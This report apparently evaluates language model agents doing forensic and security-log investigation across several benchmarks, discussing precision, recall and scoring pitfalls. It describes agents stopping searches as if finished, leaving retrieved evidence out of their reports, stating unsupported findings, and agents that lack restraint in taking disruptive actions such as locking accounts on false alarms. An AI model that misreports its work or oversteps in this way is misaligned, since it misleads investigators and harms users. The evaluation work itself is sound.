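# How Reliable Are Language Model Agents in Investigative and Forensic Work?

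## How investigations use language model agents, and how their accuracy is measured

Digital investigation means working out what happened on a computer, network or online account from the traces that people and programs leave there. Companies investigate after a break-in, police examine seized phones and laptops, and journalists use public information. Much of the work is reading, and most of what investigators read is irrelevant.

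Security teams and researchers now give part of that reading to language model agents. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, choosing a tool, reading the result and deciding the next step. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, limits what it can access and checks its output. How reliable an agent is depends on which step of the investigation it takes over and on how accuracy is defined in the test.

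### One intrusion, from alert to report

In an invented case, a building firm with forty staff stores its mail and files with a cloud provider. The provider keeps logs, which are time-ordered records of what happened on the service. At 02:14 on a Tuesday, the firm's security software raises an alert, an automatic warning that logged activity matches a suspicious pattern. Someone has signed in to the account of Dana, a bookkeeper, from a country where the firm has no staff.

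The first step, called triage, is to decide whether the alert reflects a real attack and how urgent it is. Dana may just be on holiday. An agent can check her earlier sign-ins and calendar in about a minute, and in this case neither explains the alert.

*Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), published by the US standards institute NIST, divides the work that follows into four stages: collection, examination, analysis and reporting. In the collection stage, the firm's technician exports the sign-in and mail logs and makes a disk image of Dana's laptop, an exact copy of everything on its drive. The technician then computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the data, for both the original and the copy. If the digests match, the copy is faithful, and all later work uses it. An agent can list the sources worth collecting and run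 the export commands, but collection is probably the stage least suited to handing over. An agent adds little to the copying, which ordinary tools already do exactly, and a wrong command on the original laptop could destroy irreplaceable evidence.

Examination means finding the few relevant items in the collected data. Kent and colleagues give the example of a firewall log with millions of records, only five of which relate to the event. On Dana's laptop, the artefacts (traces on a device that bear on what happened) are an email attachment she opened on Monday afternoon and a scheduled task that appeared two minutes later. The task starts a hidden program whenever the laptop boots. It is a persistence mechanism, a change an intruder makes to keep access after a restart or clean-up. Searching for artefacts across many file formats suits an agent well because the work is tedious and easy to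 repeat.

Analysis connects the items. The attachment came from an address that differs by one letter from that of the firm's timber supplier, and public registration records show that somebody bought the lookalike domain four days earlier. Checking those records is a simple example of open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is investigation using publicly available material. An agent can propose such links quickly, but it can also propose links that only sound right.

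The same danger arises in the report. The hidden program may have stolen Dana's password, or she may have used the same password on another site that leaked it. When the evidence leaves two plausible explanations, Kent and colleagues want the report to consider both. If an agent's draft states flatly that the program stole the password, it contains an unsupported finding, meaning a statement that the supplied evidence does not establish, even if it is true.

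### The agent loop

Suppose the agent starts with only the alert. Its first tool call (one recorded request to run a program or query, together with the result) searches the sign-in log for every sign-in to Dana's account in the past thirty days and returns sixty-one rows. Sixty are from the office or Dana's home, and one is from the foreign address. The model reads the rows and writes a new query to find which other accounts were entered from that address. This returns two rows, one for Dana at 02:14 and one for the firm's director at 02:31. The director was not mentioned in the alert, but the model now searches the mail log for anything the director's account did after 02:31. It finds a new rule that forwards every message containing the word "invoice" to an outside address.

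Real tests follow the same pattern, with more obstacles. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a database of 57 log tables from a fictional company and no description of the columns. The agents had to work out the layout as they went, rewriting any query that produced an error or an empty result. Models whose queries ran successfully more often also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.86, so a good part of the score reflects how well a model can query the database.

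Long results cause another problem, because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) added a step in which the model summarizes each tool's output before planning its next action. Without that step, GPT-4o exceeded its text limit in 11 of 25 scenarios. GPT-5, which can hold far more text, never exceeded its limit, and it scored slightly better on some tasks without the summaries. Summaries can also omit evidence, and the model cannot base its next query on a row that was left out.

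The main weakness of the loop is that each step depends on the ones before it. If the agent had asked only about Dana, it would never have come across the director's account, and the finished report would have looked no worse. Jajodia and colleagues saw the same dependence in their agents' failures. An agent that could not extract a malicious PDF from a recording of network traffic also failed the later questions about that PDF.

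### Precision, recall and false positive rate

Suppose the logs in Dana's case contain 1,000 records, 20 of which belong to the intrusion, and the agent reports 10 records as suspicious.

| | Part of the intrusion | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not reported | 11 | 979 | 990 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Suppose 20 of 1,000 items are true findings and the other 980 are harmless. An agent reports 10 items, and 9 of them are true findings. Precision is the share of reported findings that are true, which is 9/10, or 90%. Recall is the share of true findings that the agent reported, which is 9/20, or 45%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the agent wrongly reported, which is 1/980, or about 0.1%.

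A manager who checks all ten reported records will find nine correct and will reasonably think well of the agent. This check measures the report's precision, but it doesn't reveal the eleven records the agent missed. If the director's forwarding rule is among them, the intruder will keep reading the firm's invoices. Measuring recall requires searching again, which takes much more work.

The false positive rate can mislead in the other direction. A less cautious agent might find all 20 intrusion records but also report 5% of the 980 harmless ones, which adds 49 false entries. Only 20 of the 69 entries in its report would be real intrusion records, a precision of 29%. Where harmless records greatly outnumber intrusion records, as they do in most logs, even a small false positive rate can fill a report with false leads.

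Both patterns occur in real cases. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on GPT-6 Astra on 24 past incidents. Starting from a few known transfers in each, the agent traced stolen or laundered cryptocurrency through public transfer records. In the PlusToken case, all 903 transfers it submitted were correct, but the case had 48,074 relevant transfers, so recall was 1.88%. In a much smaller case, labelled ATO, it found all 51 relevant transfers but submitted 333 in total, so precision was 15.3%.

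### Answer, evidence and completeness

A test can measure whether an agent's answer is right, whether the agent produced the evidence for that answer, or how completely it searched. A good score on one of these measures is only weak evidence of a good score on the others.

An agent's measured accuracy also depends on whether a study counts single questions or whole scenarios. Jajodia and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 25 scenarios, each with several questions. It answered 81.7% of the questions correctly on average, but got every question right in only 8 scenarios. The first figure is more relevant to a team that wants help with single questions, and the second to a team that hopes to hand over whole incidents.

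An agent can also reach the right answer without investigating. If most alerts of some type are real, an agent that always replies "real attack" will score well on them. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) use the term "alert parroting" for reports that only restate the alert. They therefore score separately any findings that were not in the alert and that the agent could reach only by using its tools. The agent they tested recognised 97.1% of real attacks but reported only 41.9% of these further findings. The 41.9% figure looks too high, because the paper's own figures by attack type range from 18.0% to 41.9%, and weighting them by the number of cases gives about 34%.

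Agents can find relevant evidence and then leave it out of their reports. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DiagChain*, asked agents to rebuild attacks as ordered steps and cite the records supporting each step, then compared the records each agent retrieved with those it cited. On average, GPT-5.5 retrieved 84.5% of the relevant evidence and cited 61.9%.

A log of what the agent retrieved makes low recall much easier to interpret. Recall was under 2% in both the PlusToken and BadgerDAO cases from Fu and colleagues. In PlusToken, the agent stopped searching too early, when its queries had returned only 2.49% of the relevant transfers. In BadgerDAO, its queries returned all 189 relevant transfers, so more searching would not have helped. The agent submitted six transfers, and the only correct one was the clue it had started from.

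### Ground truth and model judges

These figures all require ground truth, the answer known to be right, against which a tester scores the investigation. The cleanest way to get it is to stage the attack. Begimher and colleagues replayed 129 patterns from past incidents in cloud accounts that they controlled, and security engineers then listed what a thorough investigation should find. Pairs of engineers agreed on whether the alert was real in 94.2% of cases, while their lists of further findings overlapped by 81.3% on average. Experts do not entirely agree on what a complete investigation contains, and this disagreement makes recall scores less certain.

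Labels taken from existing records also have gaps. Liu and colleagues warn that the records missing from their reference answers may not be harmless. A scorer that assumes they are will penalise an agent for a true finding that the labellers missed. The opposite happened in Fu and colleagues' Lendf.Me case, where the labels included transfers that had moved no money. The agent retrieved every relevant transfer but left out 193, all but one of them these zero-value transfers, and its recall was only 63.5%. Whether leaving them out counts as a failure depends on what the investigator wanted to know.

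The wording of a test question can contain hints that nobody would supply in a live incident. Jajodia and colleagues took their scenarios from training sites for security analysts, where a typical question is which address was responsible for a port scan (a sweep of a machine's connection points to see which are open). This wording implies that a scan occurred, so they instead asked whether there was any evidence of scanning and, if so, from where. In one trial, GPT-4o mini named the wrong machine under the original wording and the right one under the new wording. On a different question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right under the original wording and wrong after the rewrite removed a hint about the type of file to look for.

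Testers then compare the agent's report with the ground truth. Because reports are free text, they often use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's report against a checklist. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o for this and checked its decisions by hand. Begimher and colleagues tried a model judge for matching findings but dropped it because human annotators frequently disagreed with its decisions. They switched to a formula that measures overlap in wording, which agreed with the annotators 91.3% of the time. The formula takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but it can treat contradictory statements as a match, since "the intruder copied the files" and "the intruder never copied the files" share nearly all their words. A gap of two or three points between agents may therefore reflect only the scoring method.

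### Reading a score from a model that has been replaced

Published scores lag behind the models on sale because careful tests take a long time to build. Jajodia and colleagues spent six months just reviewing and revising their scenarios. By the time their paper appeared in March 2026, Anthropic and Google had retired two of the eleven models it covered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The language model the team used as a judge was also retired, so they finished the scoring with its successor.

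Wu and colleagues first posted their test in July 2025 and later added newer models. GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, averaged 0.293 points per question, and Claude Opus 4.5, the newest, averaged 0.606. These averages are not the shares of questions answered correctly, because a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one can still earn up to 0.4 points for each intermediate clue it contains. Anyone who judged agents by GPT-4o's score would have been badly out of date within about eighteen months of that model's release.

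As a rough rule, current models do better than old scores suggest, but there are exceptions. The small o3-mini averaged 41.1% on the questions of Jajodia and colleagues, while the older GPT-4o averaged 57.9%. Scores also depend on the harness as much as on the model. Under a shorter limit on steps, Wu and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score from 0.26 to 0.354 just by adding three worked examples to its instructions. Public tests can also leak into the training data of later models, so a gain on an old test is weaker evidence of progress than the same gain on a new one.

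Some low scores have little to do with the model. Begimher and colleagues' agent did worst on attacks that ran malicious files, where it reported 18.0% of the further findings. Its only log recorded actions on the cloud account but not which programs ran inside each server, so a better model could not have retrieved those events either. Limits on searching have a similar effect. Fu and colleagues ran four models on their largest case, the theft from the exchange Bybit, with a cap of 50 rounds each. None retrieved more than about 2.2% of the relevant transfers, and GPT-6 Astra, the newest, retrieved slightly less than the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

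## Searching logs for answers and for attacks

An investigator can ask an agent a specific question about a log database, such as which address an intruder used to enter a particular account. The investigator can also hand over the logs and ask the agent to find any attacks in them, which security teams call threat hunting. In tests published in 2026, the best agent at answering questions earned about 61% of the available points, while the best at threat hunting flagged under 4% of the malicious records. Part of that gap comes from how the two tasks were scored, and much of the rest probably comes from having a question to narrow the search.

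### How an agent searches a log database

A log database keeps its records in tables, such as one for sign-ins, one for email and one for programs that ran on laptops. An agent usually searches them with SQL, the standard language for database queries. In one run by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o had to find an account's security identifier, the permanent number that Windows gives each account. The agent found the user's ID in the sign-in table, searched two email tables for the ID of a relevant message, and used that message ID to find the security identifier. The reference solution went straight from the user ID to the security identifier. The agent's longer route also worked, but the extra steps gave it more chances to make a mistake.

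The agent first has to learn how the database is laid out. ExCyTIn-Bench, the test used in this run, has about 1,700 columns across 57 tables. Wu and colleagues considered a full description too long for the agent's instructions, so the agent lists the tables and looks inside the ones that seem relevant. If it never opens the right table, good queries on the other tables won't help.

A failed query can be hard to notice when it returns an empty result instead of an error. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, or that the agent searched for "Dana" in a column that stores numeric IDs. Truncated results can also mislead. Wu and colleagues capped results at 15 rows per query, so an agent whose query matched 400 sign-ins would see fewer than 4% of them unless it narrowed the search.

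Next, the agent takes a detail from the result, such as an account or a network address, and looks for it in another table. A detail that many people share is a poor choice. For example, everyone in an office may use the same internet address, so a search for it returns the whole staff. Harmless activity can also resemble an attack. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) planted such activity in simulated company logs, including sign-ins by travelling employees from an unfamiliar country on an unknown device. To tell these sign-ins from ones made with a stolen password, the agent has to check what is normal for that employee.

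Finally, the agent has to decide when to stop. When answering a question, it can stop once it has an answer of the right kind, but when hunting for attacks, it can't tell whether it has found every malicious record because it doesn't know how many exist. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that some models in a hunting test stopped with queries still available, as if they had finished.

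### Answering questions: ExCyTIn-Bench

Wu and colleagues took their logs from the Microsoft cloud account of Alpine Ski House, a fictional company used for product demonstrations. They staged eight copies of real attacks there, including a ransomware campaign and an email fraud. The attacks lasted from 11 minutes to more than five days.

The questions come from the alerts that security software raised during these attacks. Each alert lists the accounts, devices, files and addresses involved, called entities. The team built a graph linking each alert to its entities, so two alerts about the same laptop connect through that laptop. They then chose pairs of alerts, and for each pair a language model wrote a question that gives the first alert and some of its entities as background and asks for an entity from the second. For example, a question might describe a phishing email to an employee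 and ask which file later ran on the employee's laptop.

The graph also shows the route to the answer, so the scorer can give partial credit. Suppose the route runs from a user ID to a message ID to a security identifier. An answer with the right security identifier earns 1 point. An answer with the wrong one still earns 0.4 points if it includes the right message ID, and another 0.16 if it includes the right user ID.

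In 459 of the 589 test questions, the shortest route passes through at most one shared entity, so the agent has to link no more than two alerts. Investigating a real intrusion can require many such links.

The best score has risen quickly. In the 2025 version of the paper, OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score, 0.368. In October of that year, Microsoft (2025) reported 56.2% for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, and a drop of nearly 19% at lower settings. In the version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, GPT-5.1 scores 0.582 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0.606. A change of questions doesn't explain the rise, because this version still scores the models on 589 questions, despite describing a larger pool of 7,542, and lists o4-mini's 0.368 in the same table as the newer results. The public test set may have changed since, because *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, counts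 599 questions in it. Scores on that set may not be exactly comparable with the published ones.

With 589 questions, chance alone could move an average score by about 0.04 in either direction. Opus 4.5's small lead over GPT-5.1 may therefore be due to chance, but the rise from 0.368 is far too large for that.

Wu and colleagues also varied which tables the agent could search, using GPT-4o:

| Tables available | Logs of one attack | All 44 days of logs |
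|---|---|---|
| Alerts and raw logs | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| Raw logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |
| Alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |

The agent did best when it had only the alerts, because the questions and answers come from the alerts and the raw logs mostly add clutter. ExCyTIn-Bench is therefore largely a test of linking alerts that other software has already raised. The "raw logs only" row is closer to the case of an attack that set off no alert, though even there the agent had a question to guide it. The agent did only slightly worse when it searched all 44 days, probably because many of the questions include the time of the events.

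### Hunting without a question: the Cyber Defense Benchmark

In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) had agents search logs for malicious events without giving them a question to answer. They started with public recordings of 106 attack procedures, which are short sequences of attacker actions on Windows machines. A simulator combined these into longer campaigns, shifting the times and disguising the names. Each campaign became a database of 75,000 to 135,000 log records. The agent searched it with SQL and submitted the exact timestamp of each event it considered malicious.

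In an April 2026 test, five models searched logs from 26 attack campaigns for malicious events. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of them on average, and no model found them all in any run. To pass, a model needed 50% recall on every tactic, or type of attacker goal, such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine. Opus 4.6 reached that level on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, didn't reach it on any.

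Later that month the security company Simbian, whose chief executive is one of the paper's three authors, released results for 11 models. Security Today's *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) reported that none passed. Opus 4.6 came first again, finding 4.49% of the events, according to Black Hat MEA. The leading models on both this test and ExCyTIn-Bench date from late 2025 and early 2026, so current models may well do better.

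### How much of the low score comes from the scoring

The test calculates recall by counting events, and one attack can produce thousands of them, so a recall of 3.8% does not mean the agents missed nearly every attack. Suppose an intruder's password-guessing program causes 1,900 failed sign-ins, and the intruder then creates one administrator account. An agent that flags the new account and 40 of the sign-ins has a recall of 2.2% (41 of 1,901 events), but an analyst reading its report would still learn about both the guessing and the new account.

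In the test's 11-model release, Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of the events but scored 0.46 on coverage, which measures how well an agent did across the different tactics. Both figures can be right if a few tactics account for most of the events, or if coverage counts something broader than single events. Coverage is more useful to a team that wants to know whether an intruder is present, while recall of individual events matters more when the team has to list everything the intruder touched.

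Requiring exact timestamps probably explains less. The requirement can be unfair when the answer key comes from an attacker's notes. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), which used a different set of recorded attacks, found that the documented times often differed from the logs by seconds. Chona and colleagues derived their answers from detection rules instead, so their times should match the logs. An agent can copy a timestamp from a query result, although submitting thousands is laborious.

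The rules are written in Sigma, a public format for describing suspicious records, such as those in which a word processor starts a command window. A program that ran the same rules would presumably find nearly all the answers with very little computation. The agents' low score therefore measures how well they work without a tool that many security teams already have. Agents also get no credit for finding a malicious event that no rule covers, although a team would value that discovery most.

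Agents could run at most 50 queries per hunt. That is tight for 100,000 records, and a higher limit might help an agent that was still making progress. But the limit can't explain the runs in which models stopped before using all their queries.

The scoring explains much of why the figure is as low as 3.8%. But MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* reports that every model missed entire categories of attack, which is a serious failure however the results are scored.

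### What a question gives away

One ExCyTIn-Bench question was about suspicious sign-ins to the account of an employee named Nina Park, and the answer was an internet address. An agent could learn from the question that an attack had taken place, whose account to search, and what kind of value to return, so it could go straight to the sign-in records and ignore most of the database. One agent still returned three addresses, all of them wrong.

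An agent hunting through the same logs would first have to find Nina Park. It would need to decide what counts as suspicious among thousands of ordinary sign-ins, then do the same for email, files and programs. Excluding one unusually large attack, the ExCyTIn-Bench databases average about 115,000 rows, well within the range that Chona and colleagues used, so the amount of data is not the main difference between the tests.

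LEGION falls between the two. Its agents receive a short alert, such as a report that a named employee got a suspicious email at a certain time, and have to find out what else happened. The main simulated company has more than 300 employees and 600,000 logged events, and a second company has over 2 million events. Amouyal and colleagues, who work for the vendor Legion Security, ran GPT-5.5 in five agent designs on 74 types of attack.

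| Test | What the agent starts with | What the scorer counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExCyTIn-Bench | A question about a known attack | One answer, with partial credit | 0.606 average (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| LEGION | An alert naming a starting point | Addresses, domains and links in the report | 82–88% recall, 61–72% precision (GPT-5.5) |
| Cyber Defense Benchmark | Logs and no question | Timestamps of malicious events | 3.8% recall (Claude Opus 4.6) |

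The tests use different logs, models and scoring, so the differences between the rows don't measure how much a question helps. Running one agent on the same logs with and without the question would measure this better. Still, the LEGION result suggests that a single good lead helps a great deal, even in a database several times larger.

LEGION's agents also had tools that picked out risky users or suspicious programs for them. When Amouyal and colleagues left one agent design with only SQL and a lookup service for known malicious addresses, the share of attack events that appeared in its search results fell from 91% to 84%. That loss is modest, but the lookup service was still a strong aid, and a real intruder may use an address that nobody has reported yet.

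Other models had similar recall to GPT-5.5 but varied more in precision. In the simplest agent design, GPT-5.6 Terra had 75% precision, Claude Opus 4.7 had 56% and GPT-5.6 Luna had 52%. Tripling the amount of harmless activity that looked suspicious made little difference, lowering one design's precision from 69% to 67%.

Agents did worst when no single event looked alarming. In invoice frauds that ran for weeks through ordinary-looking emails, they reached only 38–75% of the expected conclusions, depending on the design. They typically noticed the first suspicious message but didn't trace what followed. When a departing employee downloaded large numbers of files using a valid account, the range was 52–72%. Each download was permitted, and only the unusual volume indicated theft. To detect this, an agent has to compare the person's activity with their past behaviour, and a starting alert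 helps little with that.

### Spending more per investigation

In the Cyber Defense Benchmark, Opus 4.6 found twice as many events as GPT-5 but cost about 17 times as much per run, an average of $17.98 compared with $1.07. Since these are different models, the comparison doesn't show whether spending more on either one would help it find more evidence.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) examined this more directly, using Boss of the SOC, a public competition from the log-search company Splunk with 31 scored questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack. After a wrong answer, the agent received a hint and lost points for it. For 23 of the questions, it also received the answers to earlier ones, so the work was heavily guided.

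Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points with 603 tool calls, at a total cost of $28.80. DeepSeek v4 Flash earned 73.0% with 4,450 calls, at a total cost of $43.50. Kassianik and colleagues then rescored the completed runs, giving no points for any question on which an agent had spent more than 80 cents. Without this limit, GPT-5.5 scored 6.9 points higher, Opus 4.8 scored 2.6 points higher, and DeepSeek v4 Flash scored the same. On a set of hacking challenges, Opus 4.8 scored 18.8 points higher without a limit.

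Their explanation is that a hacking agent can use extra money to recover from false starts, while an investigating agent often spends it on more searches after overlooking the important field. Extra queries help little unless the agent also changes where it looks.

Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score by only 0.9 points. But the run with the higher limit cost less in total ($39.29) than the run with the lower limit, so this result is weak evidence of how doubling the actual spending would affect the score.

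Scores on ExCyTIn-Bench rose steeply as the number of turns increased from 5 to 15, then levelled off. Repeated attempts helped more. Wu and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score from 0.354 to 0.563 by allowing up to three attempts and keeping the best. However, this method uses the correct answer to decide when to retry and which attempt to keep, and an investigator on a live case doesn't have that answer.

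The high Boss of the SOC scores should also be read with caution, because the competition is years older than these models and its answers may be in their training data. Kassianik and colleagues checked for this by giving the models only the questions and no tools. Opus 4.8 still earned 50.0% of the points. Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6%, compared with 88.4% when it had its tools, so memory can't account for most of its score.

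When Kassianik and colleagues reran the three GPT-5.6 models in late July 2026, after OpenAI had verified their account, all three scored 12 to 15 points lower. GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 92.1% to 77.9%. The researchers don't attribute the drop to the verification, since the provider's systems may also have changed. A security team that relied on a single test could have been badly wrong about the model's performance within weeks.

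### Practitioners' criticism of the tests

*LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, from SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, calls ExCyTIn-Bench a "Microsoft snow globe" because all its logs come from one fictional company on one vendor's cloud, with tidy tables and eight well-known attacks. Many real companies use several cloud services and their own servers, and some of their sensors don't work properly. These differences are a fair reason not to treat 0.606 as a forecast for any particular company.

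SentinelLABS also argues that the hardest part of an investigation is deciding what to ask, and ExCyTIn-Bench supplies the questions. The results from the Cyber Defense Benchmark support this criticism. They also make SentinelLABS's complaint about missing measures, such as the time taken to detect or contain an attack, more important. Timing matters because a correct answer is of limited use if the agent finds it after the intruder has taken the data.

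SentinelLABS points out that testers often use one vendor's models to score models from the same vendor. This matters less in ExCyTIn-Bench, because the judge usually has to compare only a single name or address with the correct one. Wu and colleagues checked 163 of its decisions and found no errors. However, the judge accepts an answer that lists two addresses when only one is right, because the security experts the team consulted considered such an answer useful. If an automatic response blocked both addresses, it would cut off a harmless one.

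Simbian, which made the hunting test, has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI agents for threat hunting. It argues that models fail because they lack surrounding software of the kind it sells. That doesn't make the test wrong, but it is a reason to want independent results. Black Hat MEA, the website of a security conference, advises buyers to ask whether a product can run on their own logs, how the vendor scores it, and what makes it keep investigating when it seems to have finished. A team can check the last point itself by staging a small attack in its own systems and seeing how much of it the agent finds without being given a question to answer.

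## Deciding whether an alert is a real attack

An agent doing triage starts from a single alert and either escalates it to an analyst or closes it as harmless. In a June 2026 test, four of five models caught all ten attacks when given the surrounding logs, but two of the four also flagged about 80% of the harmless log extracts. In an October 2026 test, agents had to find the logs themselves, and every standard design closed at least 40% of the attack alerts. Wrongly closed alerts are harder to notice than false alarms, because an analyst who opens a false alarm can see that nothing is wrong, while usually nobody reopens a closed alert.

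### From the alert to a verdict

Suppose the alert in Dana's case had come from her laptop, where security software detected a script starting a hidden program. The alert gives the script's name, the machine and the time. The firm's own technician might have written such a script, so the next step is to collect the log lines from just before and after the script ran.

These lines often come from audit logs, in which the operating system records the files that programs open, the programs they start and the network connections they make. Audit logs grow quickly. In AuditBench, the test set introduced in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, one staged five-minute attack produced about 1.2 million lines.

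No model in the test could read that much at once, so the software cuts the log into chunks of consecutive lines. AuditBench used chunks of 1,000 lines for raw logs and 400 for a more compact format. The model reads each chunk separately and rates any suspicious activity as low, medium or high, and only a high rating counts as a flag.

AuditBench then combines the verdicts, counting an attack as caught if the model flags any chunk of the recording. This makes sense because an attack may take up only a few lines, but a team using the same rule on live alerts would get more false alarms from longer logs. If a model wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless chunks, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* chunks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 8.3%, the chance is 35% for five chunks and 82% for twenty. The true figures would be somewhat lower because real mistakes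 probably cluster, since the same odd-looking script can appear in several chunks.

Larger chunks reduced the number of false alarms, but an analyst would still have had to look at every recording. When the AuditBench team cut five harmless recordings into 200-line chunks, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 29 of the 39 chunks. With 1,600-line chunks, there were only seven, and it flagged all seven.

### Five models on the same logs

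AuditBench has 51 scenarios. The team recorded 25 of them on its own virtual machines and took 26 from OpTC, a large public set of audit logs from the US defence research agency DARPA. The triage task uses five attacks and five harmless recordings from the virtual machines, plus five attacks and ten harmless recordings from OpTC. Five of the harmless OpTC recordings cover the activity around false alarms from an existing attack detector, so they resemble what a triage agent would receive in practice.

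All the results below use the compact log format.

| Model | OpTC attacks caught | Harmless OpTC chunks flagged | Lab attacks caught | Harmless lab chunks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 21 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 |
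| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 |

A model that flags enough chunks can catch all five OpTC attacks by luck, because each attack recording fills three to seven chunks and flagging one of them is enough. A model that flagged 80% of chunks at random would have about a 99% chance of catching all five, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect score is almost no evidence that it can recognise an attack. A model that flagged 8.3% at random would have about a 0.5% chance, so luck is a poor explanation for GPT-5's score.

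Model size mattered less than model family. The two Gemini models made nearly the same number of false alarms, and so did the two GPT-5 models. However, GPT-5 mini missed three lab attacks that GPT-5 caught, which is a serious drawback given that it made only three fewer false alarms. All five models date from 2025, and these rates may not hold for their successors.

Once a team knows that an attack has happened, the other three tasks are to find persistence mechanisms, trace the intruder's movement between machines, and identify stolen data. GPT-5 found both data thefts in the OpTC logs without a false report, but only 1 of 19 movements between machines. So a model that recognises an attack may still be poor at tracing where the intruder went.

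### Log format, prompt wording and threshold

Each line in the compact format records one action by a program on a file, another program or a network connection. The conversion removes a lot of repetition, and it reduced the 1.2 million lines from the five-minute attack to 5,198.

For triage, AuditBench compares compact and raw logs on only three attacks and five harmless recordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 18 of 21 harmless chunks in the compact format and 7 of 32 in the raw format. GPT-5 mini caught all three attacks in raw logs but none in compact logs. Only Llama 4 Maverick did better with compact logs. Three attacks are too few to establish which format is better for triage, and the compact format helped more often on the other tasks. Raw logs are also sometimes impractical, because Windows can produce millions of lines in a few minutes.

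The team also wrote two versions of each prompt and compared them by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. In the second version, they told the model to act as a security expert and to weigh the evidence before deciding. On triage with compact logs, this version raised Llama 4 Maverick's F1 from 0.17 to 0.45, lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.22 to 0.13 and left GPT-5 mini's at 0.48.

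The new prompt worked better for finding stolen data, where F1 on compact logs rose for all four models tested. Unlike the triage prompt, that version also listed common ways of stealing data and told the models to ignore temporary and system-generated files. Telling a model which harmless activity to expect probably helps more than general advice to think carefully, and a company can list that activity from its past false alarms.

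The threshold for raising a flag matters too. When the team counted medium ratings as flags, GPT-5's false positive rate on compact logs rose by 28 percentage points, and it detected no more attacks because it had already caught all ten. GPT-5 mini caught the three attacks it had missed, but its false positive rate rose by 23 points.

### What the models' explanations reveal

Across the four tasks, 19 false alarms on compact logs were each raised by at least four of the five models. The AuditBench team read the models' explanations and found that in 18 of the 19 cases, the explanations relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or scheduled tasks. GPT-5 mini, for instance, treated a script called "invis.vbs" and a file called "login_keys_64bit.bat" as signs of password theft. In another case, the models suspected a scheduled task named "clear_logs".

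A name is weak evidence, because an administrator can reasonably call a clean-up job "clear_logs" and an intruder can choose a dull name. The explanations for 17 of the 19 cases also cited the order of events, such as one program starting another, but ordinary software does this constantly. A written explanation may not reveal what caused the verdict, though the pattern suggests what an analyst should check first.

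Four of these 19 alarms were reasonable because they involved activity that is hard to judge without knowing the company, such as a change to Outlook's spam settings. DARPA had labelled the activity harmless, but a cautious analyst might have asked about it too.

Most false alarms came from only one or two models, so the team suggests combining several models to reduce them. The gain for triage looks small, since requiring four of the five models to agree would leave 14 false alarms among the 166 harmless chunks, compared with 15 for GPT-5 alone.

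The triage explanations of true attacks were fairly accurate. A model judge compared them with a description of what the attacker had done and gave them an average score of 3.79 out of 5, lower than the averages for the other three tasks, which ranged from 4.23 to 4.64. Two researchers rated 30 explanations, and the judge's score was within one point of their consensus 93.3% of the time.

The scoring rule may partly explain the lower triage average. A model gets credit for an attack even if the chunk it flagged contains only harmless activity from the same recording. When that happens, its explanation describes the wrong events. The Gemini models, which flagged most chunks, had the lowest triage scores, at 3.34 and 3.36.

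### When real attacks are rare

GPT-5 had 100% recall and an 8.3% false positive rate on the OpTC logs. If 1 alert in 1,000 were real, an agent with those rates would flag the real one and about 83 of the 999 harmless ones. Only 1 in 84 flagged alerts, or about 1.2%, would be real.

This calculation is only an illustration, because AuditBench counts attacks by scenario and false alarms by chunk. If the logs for each alert filled five chunks and the mistakes were independent, the agent would flag about 350 harmless alerts, and only 0.3% of flagged alerts would be real attacks.

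The share of alerts that are real also varies by type. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that 5.8% of AI-related alerts between February and June 2026 were genuine risks. At that rate, the same agent would flag all 58 real alerts in 1,000, along with about 78 harmless ones, so about 43% of its flags would be correct. A company therefore needs to know how common real attacks are in its own alerts before it can interpret a published false positive rate.

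A precision of 1.2% can still be useful if the agent only sorts alerts for people, because the analyst reads 84 alerts instead of 1,000. The same precision does much more harm if the agent acts on its verdicts by disconnecting machines or locking accounts. jbarnes850 (2026), in *frontier security agents lack restraint*, warns that a model can identify every real threat and still have 82.5% false positives when it takes such actions.

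### Real attacks closed as harmless

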